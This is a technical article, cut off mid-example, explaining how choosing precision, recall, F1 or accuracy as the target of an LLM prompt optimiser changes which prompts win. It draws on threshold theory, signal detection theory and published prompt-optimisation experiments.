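# Optimising an LLM prompt for one metric: what happens to precision, recall and F1

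## How classifiers are scored and how prompts are optimised

A text classifier assigns each document, message or piece of code to one of a fixed set of categories. Building one used to mean training a model on many labelled examples. A large language model (LLM) can do the same work from written instructions alone. The user writes a prompt that describes the task, lists the permitted labels and includes the text, and the model returns a label. People who use LLMs to classify text, such as medical abstracts or possible hate speech, usually revise the prompt until some score on a set of labelled examples goes up. Prompt optimisers now automate that revision. Precision, recall and F1 are the usual scores for a classifier that looks for one kind of item. The choice between them matters because a change of wording that improves one can worsen another.

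### From a prompt to a table of counts

*Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (Yoon, Bulovic and Miller, 2025) gives a typical prompt, which asks the model whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable and tells it to answer only "Yes" or "No". A short program then turns the reply into a label. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares searching a free reply for a permitted label with restricting the model's output at each step so that it can produce only a permitted label. In its tests, a free reply with no readable label counted as wrong, so a prompt can gain or lose points through formatting alone.

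Suppose an LLM is prompted to identify which of 1,000 abstracts are relevant to a medical review, and human reviewers have already found that 100 are. "Relevant" is the positive class, the label the classifier is meant to detect. Its prevalence, the share of items that are actually positive, is 10%. Comparing the LLM's labels with the reviewers' gives four counts, which form a confusion matrix.

| | Labelled relevant | Labelled irrelevant |
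|---|---|---|
| Really relevant | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Really irrelevant | 40 false positives (FP) | 860 true negatives (TN) |

The common scores are all ratios of these counts.

| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 940 / 1,000 = 94.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 120 = 66.7% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80.0% |
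| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 220 = 72.7% |
| F2 | 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP) | 400 / 520 = 76.9% |
| F0.5 | 1.25TP / (1.25TP + 0.25FN + FP) | 100 / 145 = 69.0% |

Precision is the share of items labelled positive that are positive, and recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. If 100 of 1,000 abstracts are relevant, a classifier that labels them all relevant has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but F1 is only 18.2%. F1, F2 and F0.5 are all cases of F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), which gives more weight to recall when β is above 1, as in F2, and to precision when β is below 1, as in F0.5.

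Accuracy is the only one of these scores that counts true negatives, so it is a poor measure of performance when positives are rare. If 10% of abstracts are relevant, a classifier that labels every abstract irrelevant is 90% accurate but finds none of the relevant ones. Which of the other scores to prefer depends on how serious each kind of error is. Yoon and colleagues contrast screening, where missing a case is so serious that users accept many false positives, with case-finding, such as recruitment for a clinical trial, where the selected patients must meet the criteria.

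### Averages over several classes

The table above scores only the class "relevant". Swapping the roles of the two labels gives the scores for "irrelevant", whose F1 is 1,720 / 1,780 = 96.6%. There are three usual ways to combine the two F1 scores. The macro average is their plain mean, 84.7%, which counts each class equally however few items it has. The weighted average weights each class's F1 by its prevalence, which gives 94.2%. The micro average adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before computing F1, which gives 94.0%, the same as accuracy.

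Micro F1 equals accuracy when every item has exactly one true label and gets exactly one answer. Each error is then a false positive for the class the model chose and a false negative for the class it should have chosen, so total false positives and total false negatives both equal the number of errors. Micro precision and micro recall are therefore both correct answers divided by all answers, which is accuracy, and their harmonic mean, micro F1, has the same value. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) derives the result from the confusion matrix, where the column totals and the row totals both add up to the number of items.

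The identity fails if either condition does. If an unreadable reply counts as a false negative for the true class but not as a false positive for any other class, micro precision is higher than micro recall. For their macro F1, Cook and Song spread such replies as evenly as possible across the wrong classes. The identity also fails when the scorer leaves out a class. *Why only Micro-F1?* (2022) gives the example of relation classification, the task of naming the relation between two entities in a text, where the count usually omits correct answers for the negative class.

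An "F1" score can mean different things. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 items in three classes, 80 of them classified correctly. Micro F1 is 80.0%, but macro F1 is 75.7% because the classifier finds only half of the items in one class. If that class were rare, weighted F1 would mostly hide this weakness. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) questions why anyone would prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. Optimising a prompt for micro or weighted F1 is, for practical purposes, optimising it for accuracy.

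### What a prompt optimiser does

Most optimisers run the same loop, which Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, break down into initialisation, evaluation, selection with updating, and termination. With the final test added, it goes as follows:

1. Start from one or more candidate prompts, written by a person or by an LLM.
2. Run each candidate on labelled examples and compute the target metric, the score that the search tries to raise.
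3. Keep the candidates that score best.
4. Generate new candidates from them and go back to step 2, until the search budget (the permitted number of candidates or evaluations) runs out or the score stops rising.
5. Run the winning prompt on held-out examples, which played no part in the search, and report that score.

In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) applied such a loop to four yes-or-no tasks, including hate speech and sarcasm detection, with 50 examples for development and 150 for testing. Their program, ProTeGi, collects examples that the current prompt gets wrong and passes them in groups of four to an LLM, which writes four criticisms of the prompt for each group. It then edits the prompt once per criticism and paraphrases each edit twice. It keeps the four prompts with the best estimated F1 from a random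 sample of the results for the next round, and the search runs for six steps. F1 on the test examples rose by an average of 15.3% over the starting prompt. This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best test score among the final prompts, which means the test examples were partly used to choose the prompt.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses one set of examples to find errors, a validation set to choose the best prompt, and a test set only for the final score. Keeping these sets separate matters because when many prompts are compared on a few dozen examples, the highest-scoring one may lead partly by luck.

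Methods differ most in how they generate candidate prompts. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), an LLM guesses many instructions that would explain a few input-output pairs, and the program keeps those that score best. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the LLM earlier prompts with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best, and asks for a better one. ProTeGi uses written criticism of errors, as does the more recent *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which also uses the model's reasoning traces. In evolutionary search, such as *EvoPrompt* (2023), an LLM mutates and recombines parent prompts, and the better scorers survive. Other programs choose worked examples to put into the prompt. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025) used an optimiser of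 this kind, from the DSPy programming framework, to try out random sets of examples.

### Where the target metric enters

Prompt optimisers always use the metric to select prompts. ProTeGi scores each prompt on a set of data with a function m and returns the prompt with the highest score, so switching from F1 to recall means replacing only m. *PromptFlow* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a setting for the metric, with F1 as the default and precision or recall as alternatives, and carries the top three prompts into each new round. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) first builds a pool of prompts and then uses validation examples to evaluate them, but it still returns the prompt with the highest validation score.

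In some methods the metric also influences which prompts are proposed, because the LLM that writes the next prompt sees the scores of earlier ones. The template that *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) reproduces lists each earlier prompt with a score from 0 to 100 and states that higher is better. The score alone doesn't show which type of error lowered it. GEPA's feedback function returns a number together with text, such as the criteria that an answer failed, and the template in *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) combines the score with results for single examples and the evaluator's comments. Whoever writes that evaluator can use the comments to explain that a false alarm is worse than a miss.

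ProTeGi gives its critic examples that the prompt misclassified, both missed positives and false alarms, without indicating the target metric. If the target were precision, some of the proposed edits would still be aimed at recovering missed positives, and only the selection step would favour precision.

Zhou and colleagues average a score computed separately for each example, as do Agrawal and colleagues. This suits accuracy, since each answer is right or wrong by itself, but not precision, whose denominator is the number of items the model labelled positive across the whole set. A correctly rejected abstract, for example, has no precision of its own. An optimiser that targets precision, recall or F1 therefore has to compute it over a batch, and small batches make these scores noisy. At 10% prevalence, a random batch of ten abstracts contains one relevant abstract on average, and with just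 one, recall can only be 0% or 100%.

### Moving along a curve and moving to a better one

A conventional classifier gives each item a probability, and its user sets a threshold above which an item counts as positive. Lowering the threshold labels more items positive, which usually raises recall and lowers precision. Changing the threshold doesn't change how the classifier ranks the items. The pairs of precision and recall it can reach this way form its trade-off curve, and the pair at the chosen threshold is its operating point. An LLM that answers only "Yes" or "No" has no threshold to adjust, so it can be evaluated at only one point, as Yoon and colleagues note. Changing the prompt can move that point in two ways.

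In the abstracts example, Prompt A gave the counts in the confusion matrix above. Prompt B adds an instruction to include an abstract when in doubt. Prompt C instead explains what makes an abstract relevant, and the model gets better at telling relevant abstracts from irrelevant ones. The figures for B and C are invented for illustration.

| | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
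| Prompt A | 80 | 40 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 72.7% | 2.54 |
| Prompt B | 90 | 93 | 49.2% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 2.54 |
| Prompt C | 90 | 40 | 69.2% | 90.0% | 78.3% | 2.98 |

B is further along the same curve as A. It finds ten more relevant abstracts than A but also raises 53 more false alarms. C lies on a better curve. B and C both have 90% recall, so an optimiser that selects on recall ranks them equally.

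The last column comes from signal detection theory, a framework from psychophysics that separates how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of item from how readily the observer says yes. With H for the share of positives labelled positive (the same thing as recall), FA for the share of negatives labelled positive, and z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the two quantities as

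d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

Sensitivity, d′, is higher on a better curve. The criterion, c, marks the position along the curve, and a lower c means more positive answers. These formulas assume that the evidence for positives and the evidence for negatives follow bell curves of equal width, so the quality of the d′ estimate depends on that assumption.

Sensitivity and criterion can vary separately in practice. On a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool only when it should, Dong and colleagues found two models with nearly the same balanced accuracy (the mean of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate), 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples. They also found that altering a model's internal activations could shift its criterion without a significant change in sensitivity, whereas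 training on correct labels raised sensitivity.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) provide the most direct evidence on prompts in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, and treated refusal as the positive answer. The prompt family had a clear effect on the criterion (partial eta squared .286, a measure of how much variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside) and a much smaller one on sensitivity (.080). Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. Sensitivity depended mostly on the model. The prompts were hand-written for a safety task, and three of the models answered only about 30 requests each, so the result does not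 establish what a long search on another task can achieve. Still, when a new prompt raises recall, movement along the curve is the first explanation to check.

A higher F1 does not show that a prompt has improved discrimination, since the prompt may only have moved the model closer to the threshold that maximises F1. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model rates building damage, makes the same point about data with many positives, where answering "yes" more readily can raise recall, accuracy and macro F1 together while discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

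The more reliable check is to plot the curve itself. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) plots precision against recall at many thresholds for set-ups where the LLM supplies class probabilities. If the LLM supplies graded confidence instead, each level can serve as a threshold and add a point to a curve, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains. Cook and Song measured how well confidence from different sources separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that scored labels by their token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77, while asking the model how sure it was or sampling its answer repeatedly reached 0.57 to 0.66.

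## What the mathematics predicts for each target metric

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often items are positive. For example, 60% of the items to which it gives a probability of 0.6 are positive. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for each target metric can be calculated. An optimiser that always found this threshold would label very different numbers of items positive depending on the metric.

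### One classifier, four best thresholds

For example, a calibrated classifier might score 1,000 items, of which 100 are positive. It gives 50 items a probability of 0.9, so 45 of them are positive. It gives another 50 a probability of 0.6 (30 positives) and another 50 a probability of 0.4 (20 positives). The remaining 850 items include the last 5 positives, so their probability is about 0.006. Lowering the threshold adds these groups one at a time to the items labelled positive.

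| Groups labelled positive | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 75 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 | 95 | 55 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| All 1,000 items | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Precision, accuracy, F1 and recall each peak in a different row.

An optimiser maximises expected accuracy by labelling an item positive whenever its probability p of being positive is above 0.5, because a positive label is correct with probability p and a negative label with probability 1 − p. In the example, it labels the 0.9 and 0.6 groups positive. *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) describes the 0.5 threshold as well known and adds that the best classifier for a broad family of other metrics also applies a threshold to the probability, but the threshold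 depends on the metric.

Recall never falls when more items are labelled positive, so it is highest when every item is. In the example, precision is then 0.10. Precision is highest for the 0.9 group, but labelling a single item from that group gives the same expected precision, 0.90, as labelling all of them, so an optimiser targeting precision has no reason to label the whole group. With only one item labelled, recall is at most 1%. Sumpter (2026) points out in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* that labelling only the highest-scoring item can give perfect precision.

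With an F1 target, the optimiser selects the 0.4 group as well as the items that an accuracy target would select. This adds 20 true positives and 30 false positives. Precision falls from 0.75 to 0.63 and recall rises from 0.75 to 0.95, but F1 rises by only 0.01, so F1 alone would barely show how much the classifier's behaviour has changed.

### Why F1 puts the threshold at half its own maximum

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure*, prove that with calibrated probabilities the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Their proof asks what happens when a small group of items changes from a negative to a positive label:

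1. Fix the labels of all other items, and let TP, FP and FN count only those. The small group holds x positives and y negatives, all with nearly the same probability p.
2. If the group gets a positive label, F1 is 2(TP + x) / (2(TP + x) + FP + y + FN). If it gets a negative label, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + x).
3. Rearranging shows that the positive label is at least as good when x/y ≥ TP / (TP + FP + FN + x). As the group shrinks, the x on the right vanishes and leaves TP / (TP + FP + FN). This is the Jaccard index, J, the overlap between the items labelled positive and the real positives as a share of the two sets combined.
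4. Calibration means that x/y = p/(1 − p). The condition p/(1 − p) ≥ J is the same as p ≥ J/(1 + J), which equals TP / (2TP + FP + FN), or F1/2.

At the best threshold, moving any group to the other side cannot improve F1, so the F1 in the last step is the maximum, written F*. The best threshold is therefore F*/2.

The same rule follows more quickly from the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), whose denominator equals the number of items labelled positive plus the number of real positives. Labelling one more item positive adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1. In the example, F1 is 0.75 once the 0.9 and 0.6 groups are labelled positive, so labelling any item with a probability above 0.375 will raise it. Adding the 0.4 group raises F1 to 0.76. The threshold is then 0.38, far above the remaining items' probability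 of 0.006.

The threshold cannot exceed 0.5, because F1 cannot exceed 1. For a given calibrated classifier, the F1 optimum therefore labels positive every item that the accuracy optimum does, and often more. The size of the difference depends on how difficult the task is. If the best achievable F1 is 0.95, the threshold is 0.475 and the two targets produce nearly the same labels. If it is 0.40, the threshold is 0.20, and optimising for F1 means labelling groups of items positive even when four out of five of those labels are wrong.

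This result compares two optima. Whether optimising for F1 raises or lowers precision depends on the starting prompt. Suppose the starting prompt in the example labels the 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 groups positive, along with 170 of the remaining items, one of which is a real positive. Its precision is 0.30, its recall 0.96 and its F1 0.46. Moving to the F1 optimum more than doubles precision, to 0.63, and lowers recall by one percentage point.

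An LLM's default operating point can be far from the optimum in either direction. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) asked models that read both text and images yes-or-no questions about medical images. When asked whether a chest X-ray showed support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, one model by default said "yes" for 99.4% of the X-rays with devices but "no" for only 10.8% of those without. When asked whether an X-ray was normal, the same model labelled every image abnormal. Optimising for F1 would probably make the model say "yes" less often to the question about devices and more often to the question about normal X-rays.

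### When the classifier has no information

A classifier that cannot tell positives from negatives gives every item the same probability, which is the prevalence b if the classifier is calibrated. It follows from the F1 rule, as Lipton and colleagues prove, that this classifier gets its highest F1 by labelling every item positive, however rare positives are.

The proof takes n items, of which a = bn are positive, and gives c of them a positive label. It does not matter which ones, since the classifier cannot distinguish them. The expected number of true positives is bc, so

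expected F1 = 2bc / (a + c).

The fraction c/(a + c) grows with c, so expected F1 rises until c = n, where it equals 2b/(1 + b). With 1,000 items and a prevalence of 10%, labelling 100 items positive at random gives an expected F1 of 0.10, labelling 500 gives 0.17, and labelling all of them gives 0.18. An accuracy target would instead favour labelling nothing positive, which is 90% accurate.

The value 2b/(1 + b) is also a useful baseline, because it is the F1 of any prompt that makes the model always answer "yes". It is 0.67 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.95 at 90%. An F1 of 0.67 on a balanced development set is therefore no evidence that a prompt works.

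With only one label to assign and few positives, a classifier at this baseline would have an F1 too low for anyone to use it. When there are many labels, macro F1 can hide the problem. Lipton and colleagues found an example when they assigned terms from MeSH, the controlled vocabulary for indexing biomedical literature, to articles using their titles and abstracts. The vocabulary had 26,853 terms, and each article could receive several. They trained a linear regression model for each term on word counts, which they had compressed to speed up training. This compression can remove the words that identify a rare topic. The researchers then set thresholds to maximise micro, macro or per-article F1.

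The macro F1 thresholds led the system to assign several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents, while the micro F1 thresholds produced no strange results.

| Term | Times assigned | Highest F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Adult | 1,063 | 0.700 | 0.350 |
| Phosphinic Acids | 1,401 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.00047 | 0.00023 |

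Each threshold is half the term's highest F1, as the theorem requires. This gives a sensible threshold for "Humans", but the model had almost no information about "Platypus", so its highest F1 and threshold were both close to zero, and hundreds of documents passed the threshold. These false positives barely lowered the macro average, because the F1 for "Platypus" would have been near zero at any threshold.

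Micro F1 has the opposite weakness. It pools counts across labels, so a false positive for a rare label counts as much as one for a common label, while finding the rare label's few positives barely affects the score. If the model is uninformative for a rare label, never assigning that label maximises micro F1. Lipton and colleagues also show how strongly macro F1 depends on rare labels. If one label has a prevalence of 50% and another has 10%, assigning both to every item gives a macro F1 of 0.42. Perfect predictions for the common label alone would raise it to 0.59, compared with 0.83 for the rare label alone.

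*Detecting experimental techniques and selecting relevant documents for protein-protein interactions* reports a milder case from a text-mining competition. Setting each class's threshold to maximise its F1 improved macro F1, but the small gains on very small classes came with many false positives and a significantly lower micro F1. The team chose thresholds by per-class accuracy instead. The problem affected their support vector machines but not their logistic regression models, which seemed to handle small classes better.

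The MeSH result applies most directly to prompts that let a model assign several labels to one item. If each item can have only one label, a document wrongly labelled "Platypus" doesn't get its correct label, which lowers the other classes' scores.

### F1 belongs to a batch

For accuracy, the best label for an item depends only on that item's probability. For F1 it also depends on the other items, because they help to determine F*. Suppose that in the 1,000-item example the probability of the 0.6 group rises to 0.9, which brings the expected number of positives to 115. Labelling only that group's 100 items positive gives an F1 of 180/215, or 0.84, so the threshold for a positive label is half of that, 0.42. The 0.4 group now falls below the threshold, although its own probability hasn't changed.

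Lipton and colleagues give a starker example, in which the best label for an item with a probability of 0.1 depends on the rest of its batch. The item should be labelled positive if it is the most likely positive in the batch, but negative if the batch is large and every other item has a probability of 0.5, because the highest achievable F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3.

This is a problem for the prompt optimisers described earlier that average a score over single examples. According to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*, the framework also averages this way, so a metric that returns "true" for each correct label yields accuracy, whatever the user calls it. LangChain's documentation, which covers another framework for building programs around LLMs, puts F1 in a separate category of evaluators that take the outputs for all examples at once.

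Computing F1 for each item and averaging the results does not solve the problem. A true positive on its own has an F1 of 1, and a false positive or false negative has an F1 of 0. A true negative gives 0/0, so the programmer has to choose a convention:

- If a true negative counts as 1, the average is accuracy.
- If it counts as 0, the average is TP/n. A false alarm then costs no more than a correct rejection, and the best strategy is to label everything positive.
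- If the average leaves true negatives out, it equals the Jaccard index, which rises and falls with F1 and therefore ranks prompts in the same order.

A single line of code can thus decide which row of the example table an optimiser prefers.

Accuracy can be a poor substitute for F1. Suppose 100 items each have a 0.4 probability of being positive and another 900 have a probability of zero. Maximising accuracy means labelling nothing positive, which gives an F1 of zero, whereas labelling the 100 uncertain items positive gives 80/140, or 0.57. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, 2013) finds that minimising Hamming loss, the share of individual labels that are wrong, can in the worst case leave the F-measure far below the best achievable value.

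### Turning F1 into a price for each error

There is a way to optimise F1 one item at a time, provided that misses and false alarms have the right costs. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, in *Optimizing F-Measures by Cost-Sensitive Classification*, prove that the classifier with the highest F1 is also the one with the lowest value of

(1 − F*/2) × FN + (F*/2) × FP.

If a is the number of real positives, F1 equals 2(a − FN) / (2a − FN + FP). No classifier's F1 exceeds F*, and rearranging that inequality gives (2 − F*) × FN + F* × FP ≥ 2a(1 − F*). The two sides are equal only for classifiers that reach F*, so those classifiers have the smallest weighted sum of errors. Dividing the weights by two gives the costs above.

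In the 1,000-item example the best F1, F*, is 0.76, so a miss has a weight of 0.62 and a false alarm 0.38. Labelling only the 0.9 group gives a total weighted error of 36.0. Adding the 0.6 group lowers it to 25.0, adding the 0.4 group lowers it to 24.0, and labelling everything raises it to 342.0. The minimum is in the same row as the highest F1. A miss counts (2 − F*)/F* times as much as a false alarm, which is about 1.6 here. This ratio rises to 3 when the best F1 is 0.5 and falls towards 1 as the best F1 approaches 1.

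F* is unknown before the search, so Puthiya Parambath and colleagues train classifiers with a range of error penalties and keep the one with the highest F1. They also prove that approximately correct penalties give an approximately optimal F1. A prompt optimiser could do the same by running several searches, each with a different penalty for misses, and comparing the winning prompts by F1 over a whole batch.

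Unlike the threshold theorem, this result holds for any set of classifiers on any data, even classifiers that give no scores. It therefore applies to a list of candidate prompts, and we can use it to compare accuracy and F1 targets without thresholds. Call the prompt with the fewest errors the accuracy winner and the prompt with the highest F1 on the same examples the F1 winner. The F1 winner never misses more positives than the accuracy winner. Suppose it did. The accuracy winner makes no more errors in total, so any extra false alarms it raises cannot outnumber the misses it avoids. Misses have more weight than false alarms whenever F* is below 1, so the accuracy winner would have the lower weighted error total, which contradicts the theorem.

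The F1 winner therefore has at least as high a recall as the accuracy winner. It also has at least as many false positives, because it makes at least as many errors overall and no more false negatives. At most half of its net additional positive labels are correct, so if the accuracy winner's precision is 50% or more, the F1 winner's cannot be higher. These results hold exactly on the examples that the optimiser used to compare the prompts, but sampling error can reverse them on new examples.

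The same approach covers every F-beta score. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (2015), an extended version of the three researchers' paper, gives a miss a weight of 1 + β² − F* and a false alarm a weight of F*, where F* is now the highest F-beta. With calibrated probabilities, this puts the threshold at F*/(1 + β²). Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) note in *Optimizing F-Measures* that F-beta becomes precision when β is 0 and approaches recall as β grows. The formula therefore covers those targets too.

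| Target metric | Best threshold | Value in the example | Groups labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | the highest precision | 0.90 | 0.9, or any part of it |
| F0.5 | 0.8 × highest F0.5 | 0.60 | 0.9, with or without 0.6 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
| F1 | 0.5 × highest F1 | 0.38 | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 |
| F2 | 0.2 × highest F2 | 0.17 | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Recall | 0 | 0 | all |

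Two classifiers tie for the best F0.5 because the threshold equals the probability of the 0.6 group. Including that group lowers precision from 0.90 to 0.75 and raises recall from 0.45 to 0.75, but F0.5 is 0.75 either way. Optimising for F0.5 could therefore produce either classifier, even though the two are very different.

### What a prompt search lacks

The threshold results assume calibrated probabilities and a threshold that the user can set anywhere. A prompt search usually has neither.

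Ye and colleagues prove that no classifier has a higher F-measure than the best threshold on the true probabilities, and that any score that ranks the items in the same order can do equally well, even if it is poorly calibrated. A user with labelled examples can therefore find a good threshold by trial. This is likely to take more examples when positives are rarer, and a threshold chosen on too small a sample may look best only by chance (the winner's curse). Without calibration, however, the user cannot calculate the threshold from F1.

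In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) found that the threshold that maximises F1 can be far from the predicted value of half the maximum F1. The data were credit-card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. A random forest came close to the prediction, with an average threshold of 0.42 and an F1 of 0.859. Logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.767 at a threshold of 0.12, about a third of the predicted value. A gradient-boosting model trained with added artificial fraud cases needed a threshold of 0.98, well above the limit of 0.5 for calibrated probabilities.

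Across 45 other tasks and four types of model, Musayev still found that replacing the default threshold of 0.5 with a searched one raised F1 by 0.059 on average. It raised F1 in 138 of the 180 combinations of task and model and lowered it in 31. The average gain was largest, at 0.120, when there were 15 to 40 negatives per positive. With fewer than five, searching lowered F1 slightly because the default was already close to the best threshold.

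The probabilities that LLMs give their answers can be far from calibrated. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model judges a statement by answering "A" or "B". Swapping which letter meant "true" greatly changed the probability the model gave the same statement. In Wienholt and colleagues' study, the model that called every X-ray abnormal ranked normal and abnormal images well. After the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.005, it recognised 94.5% of the normal images and 69.6% of the abnormal ones. They chose this threshold to maximise the sum of those two rates, not F1, but a calibrated model would be unlikely to need one so low.

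Adjusting the threshold in this way requires the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which an LLM that returns only a label does not provide. If such a model gives the more likely of the two answers, its threshold is fixed at 0.5. A new prompt does not move that threshold, but it changes the probabilities by amounts that differ from item to item, and this may change the order of the items.

The optimiser therefore chooses among scattered operating points instead of moving smoothly along one curve. If a search in the 1,000-item example produced only two prompts, one that labelled the 0.9 and 0.6 groups positive and one that labelled everything positive, the first would score higher on precision, accuracy and F1. Switching among those three targets would not change which prompt is selected, but switching to recall would add 875 false alarms.

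## Experiments that change only the target metric

The most direct test of a target metric's effect is to run the same optimiser with the same model and data, and change only the score it uses to select prompts. Wang and colleagues did this with PromptFlow on a news classification task, using F1, precision and recall as targets. Lemos and colleagues did it with a DSPy optimiser on a code-checking task, using recall and accuracy.

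Other recent experiments are harder to use because they change more than the target, or never change it. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that selects a set of written rules by macro F1. It reached a macro F1 of 0.597 on predicting hospital readmissions, against 0.517 for a prompt that only asked the model to reason step by step. The optimiser also generates its rules in a new way, so the gain does not show how much the macro F1 target contributed. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of LLMs that check citations, applied GEPA to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a single objective. The search improved results on held-out test data, but the small model did not reach the operating point of frontier models running the default prompt.

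### Three targets for news classification

Wang and colleagues used THUCNews, a collection of Chinese news texts in 14 categories, such as sports, finance and horoscopes. They drew 1,400 texts at random for the search and 600 for testing, and used GPT-4 to classify them. The prompt contains a separate description of each category. PromptFlow edits these parts one at a time using a library of operations, such as rewriting a description, adding examples or summarising past errors. It ran for ten iterations.

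PromptFlow uses the target metric both to select prompts and to decide which edits to try next. In the paper's worked example, rewriting one description raised the score from 0.645 to 0.668, so PromptFlow became more likely to rewrite that description again. Refining another description lowered the score to 0.624, so PromptFlow became less likely to refine that one again. A search that optimises precision can therefore try different edits from one that optimises recall, even if both start from the same prompt.

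Optimising for F1 raised recall and lowered precision. Optimising for precision markedly lowered both recall and F1. Optimising for recall raised recall substantially and lowered precision only slightly, so F1 rose too. Wang and colleagues conclude that F1 and recall are good targets, that targeting precision may reduce F1, and that precision is harder to improve.

The fall in recall and F1 does not support the last conclusion, that precision is hard to raise. Mathematically, targeting precision should lower recall, and usually F1, even when precision is easy to raise. A small gain in precision itself for the same search effort would be evidence of difficulty.

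Chance may also have affected the results. Wang and colleagues do not report repeating the three searches, and one ten-iteration search on this dataset with GPT-4 took about 18 hours and 265 million tokens. With 600 test items and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between targets could be due to chance. In a separate run with another model, Qwen-max, test-set F1 was 78.7% after seven iterations and 81.9% after ten.

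In the paper's main results, GPT-4 has an F1 of 76.46% on the news task with a simpler version of the optimiser and 81.91% with the full version. The appendix lists exactly the same two figures for Qwen-max after the first and tenth iterations. The paper doesn't explain the match, and at least one of the tables probably names the wrong model.

### How precision and recall can differ when each item has one label

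Each news text has one correct category. If every reply also names exactly one, micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy, so the three searches would have had the same target. The differences that Wang and colleagues found must therefore come from how they averaged over categories or from replies that named no valid category.

They do not state which average they used, but it was probably not the plain macro average. In the test results for a third model, QwQ-32b, the 14 category scores after the first iteration have a mean of 75.6%, but the overall F1 is 72.8%.

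One of PromptFlow's edits shows how averaging can make precision and recall diverge. The model had classified texts about lucky furniture arrangements as "horoscope", so PromptFlow rewrote the category's description to exclude guidance on home layout. A narrower description tends to raise the precision of "horoscope", but the model must then put the excluded texts in another category, and the average precision depends on where they go.

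In this invented example, a test set has 300 texts, with 100 each about sports, society and horoscopes. Prompt D spreads its errors evenly. Prompt E adds an instruction to answer "society" when in doubt.

| True category | D: sports | D: society | D: horoscope | E: sports | E: society | E: horoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80 | 10 | 10 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Society | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
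| Horoscope | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 35 | 65 |

With Prompt E, every "sports" and "horoscope" label is correct, so both categories have a precision of 100%. Only 100 of the 170 "society" labels are correct, which gives a precision of 58.8%. The mean precision across the three categories is 86.3%.

| Score | Prompt D | Prompt E |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (and all micro scores) | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Macro precision | 80.0% | 86.3% |
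| Macro recall | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Macro F1 | 80.0% | 77.2% |

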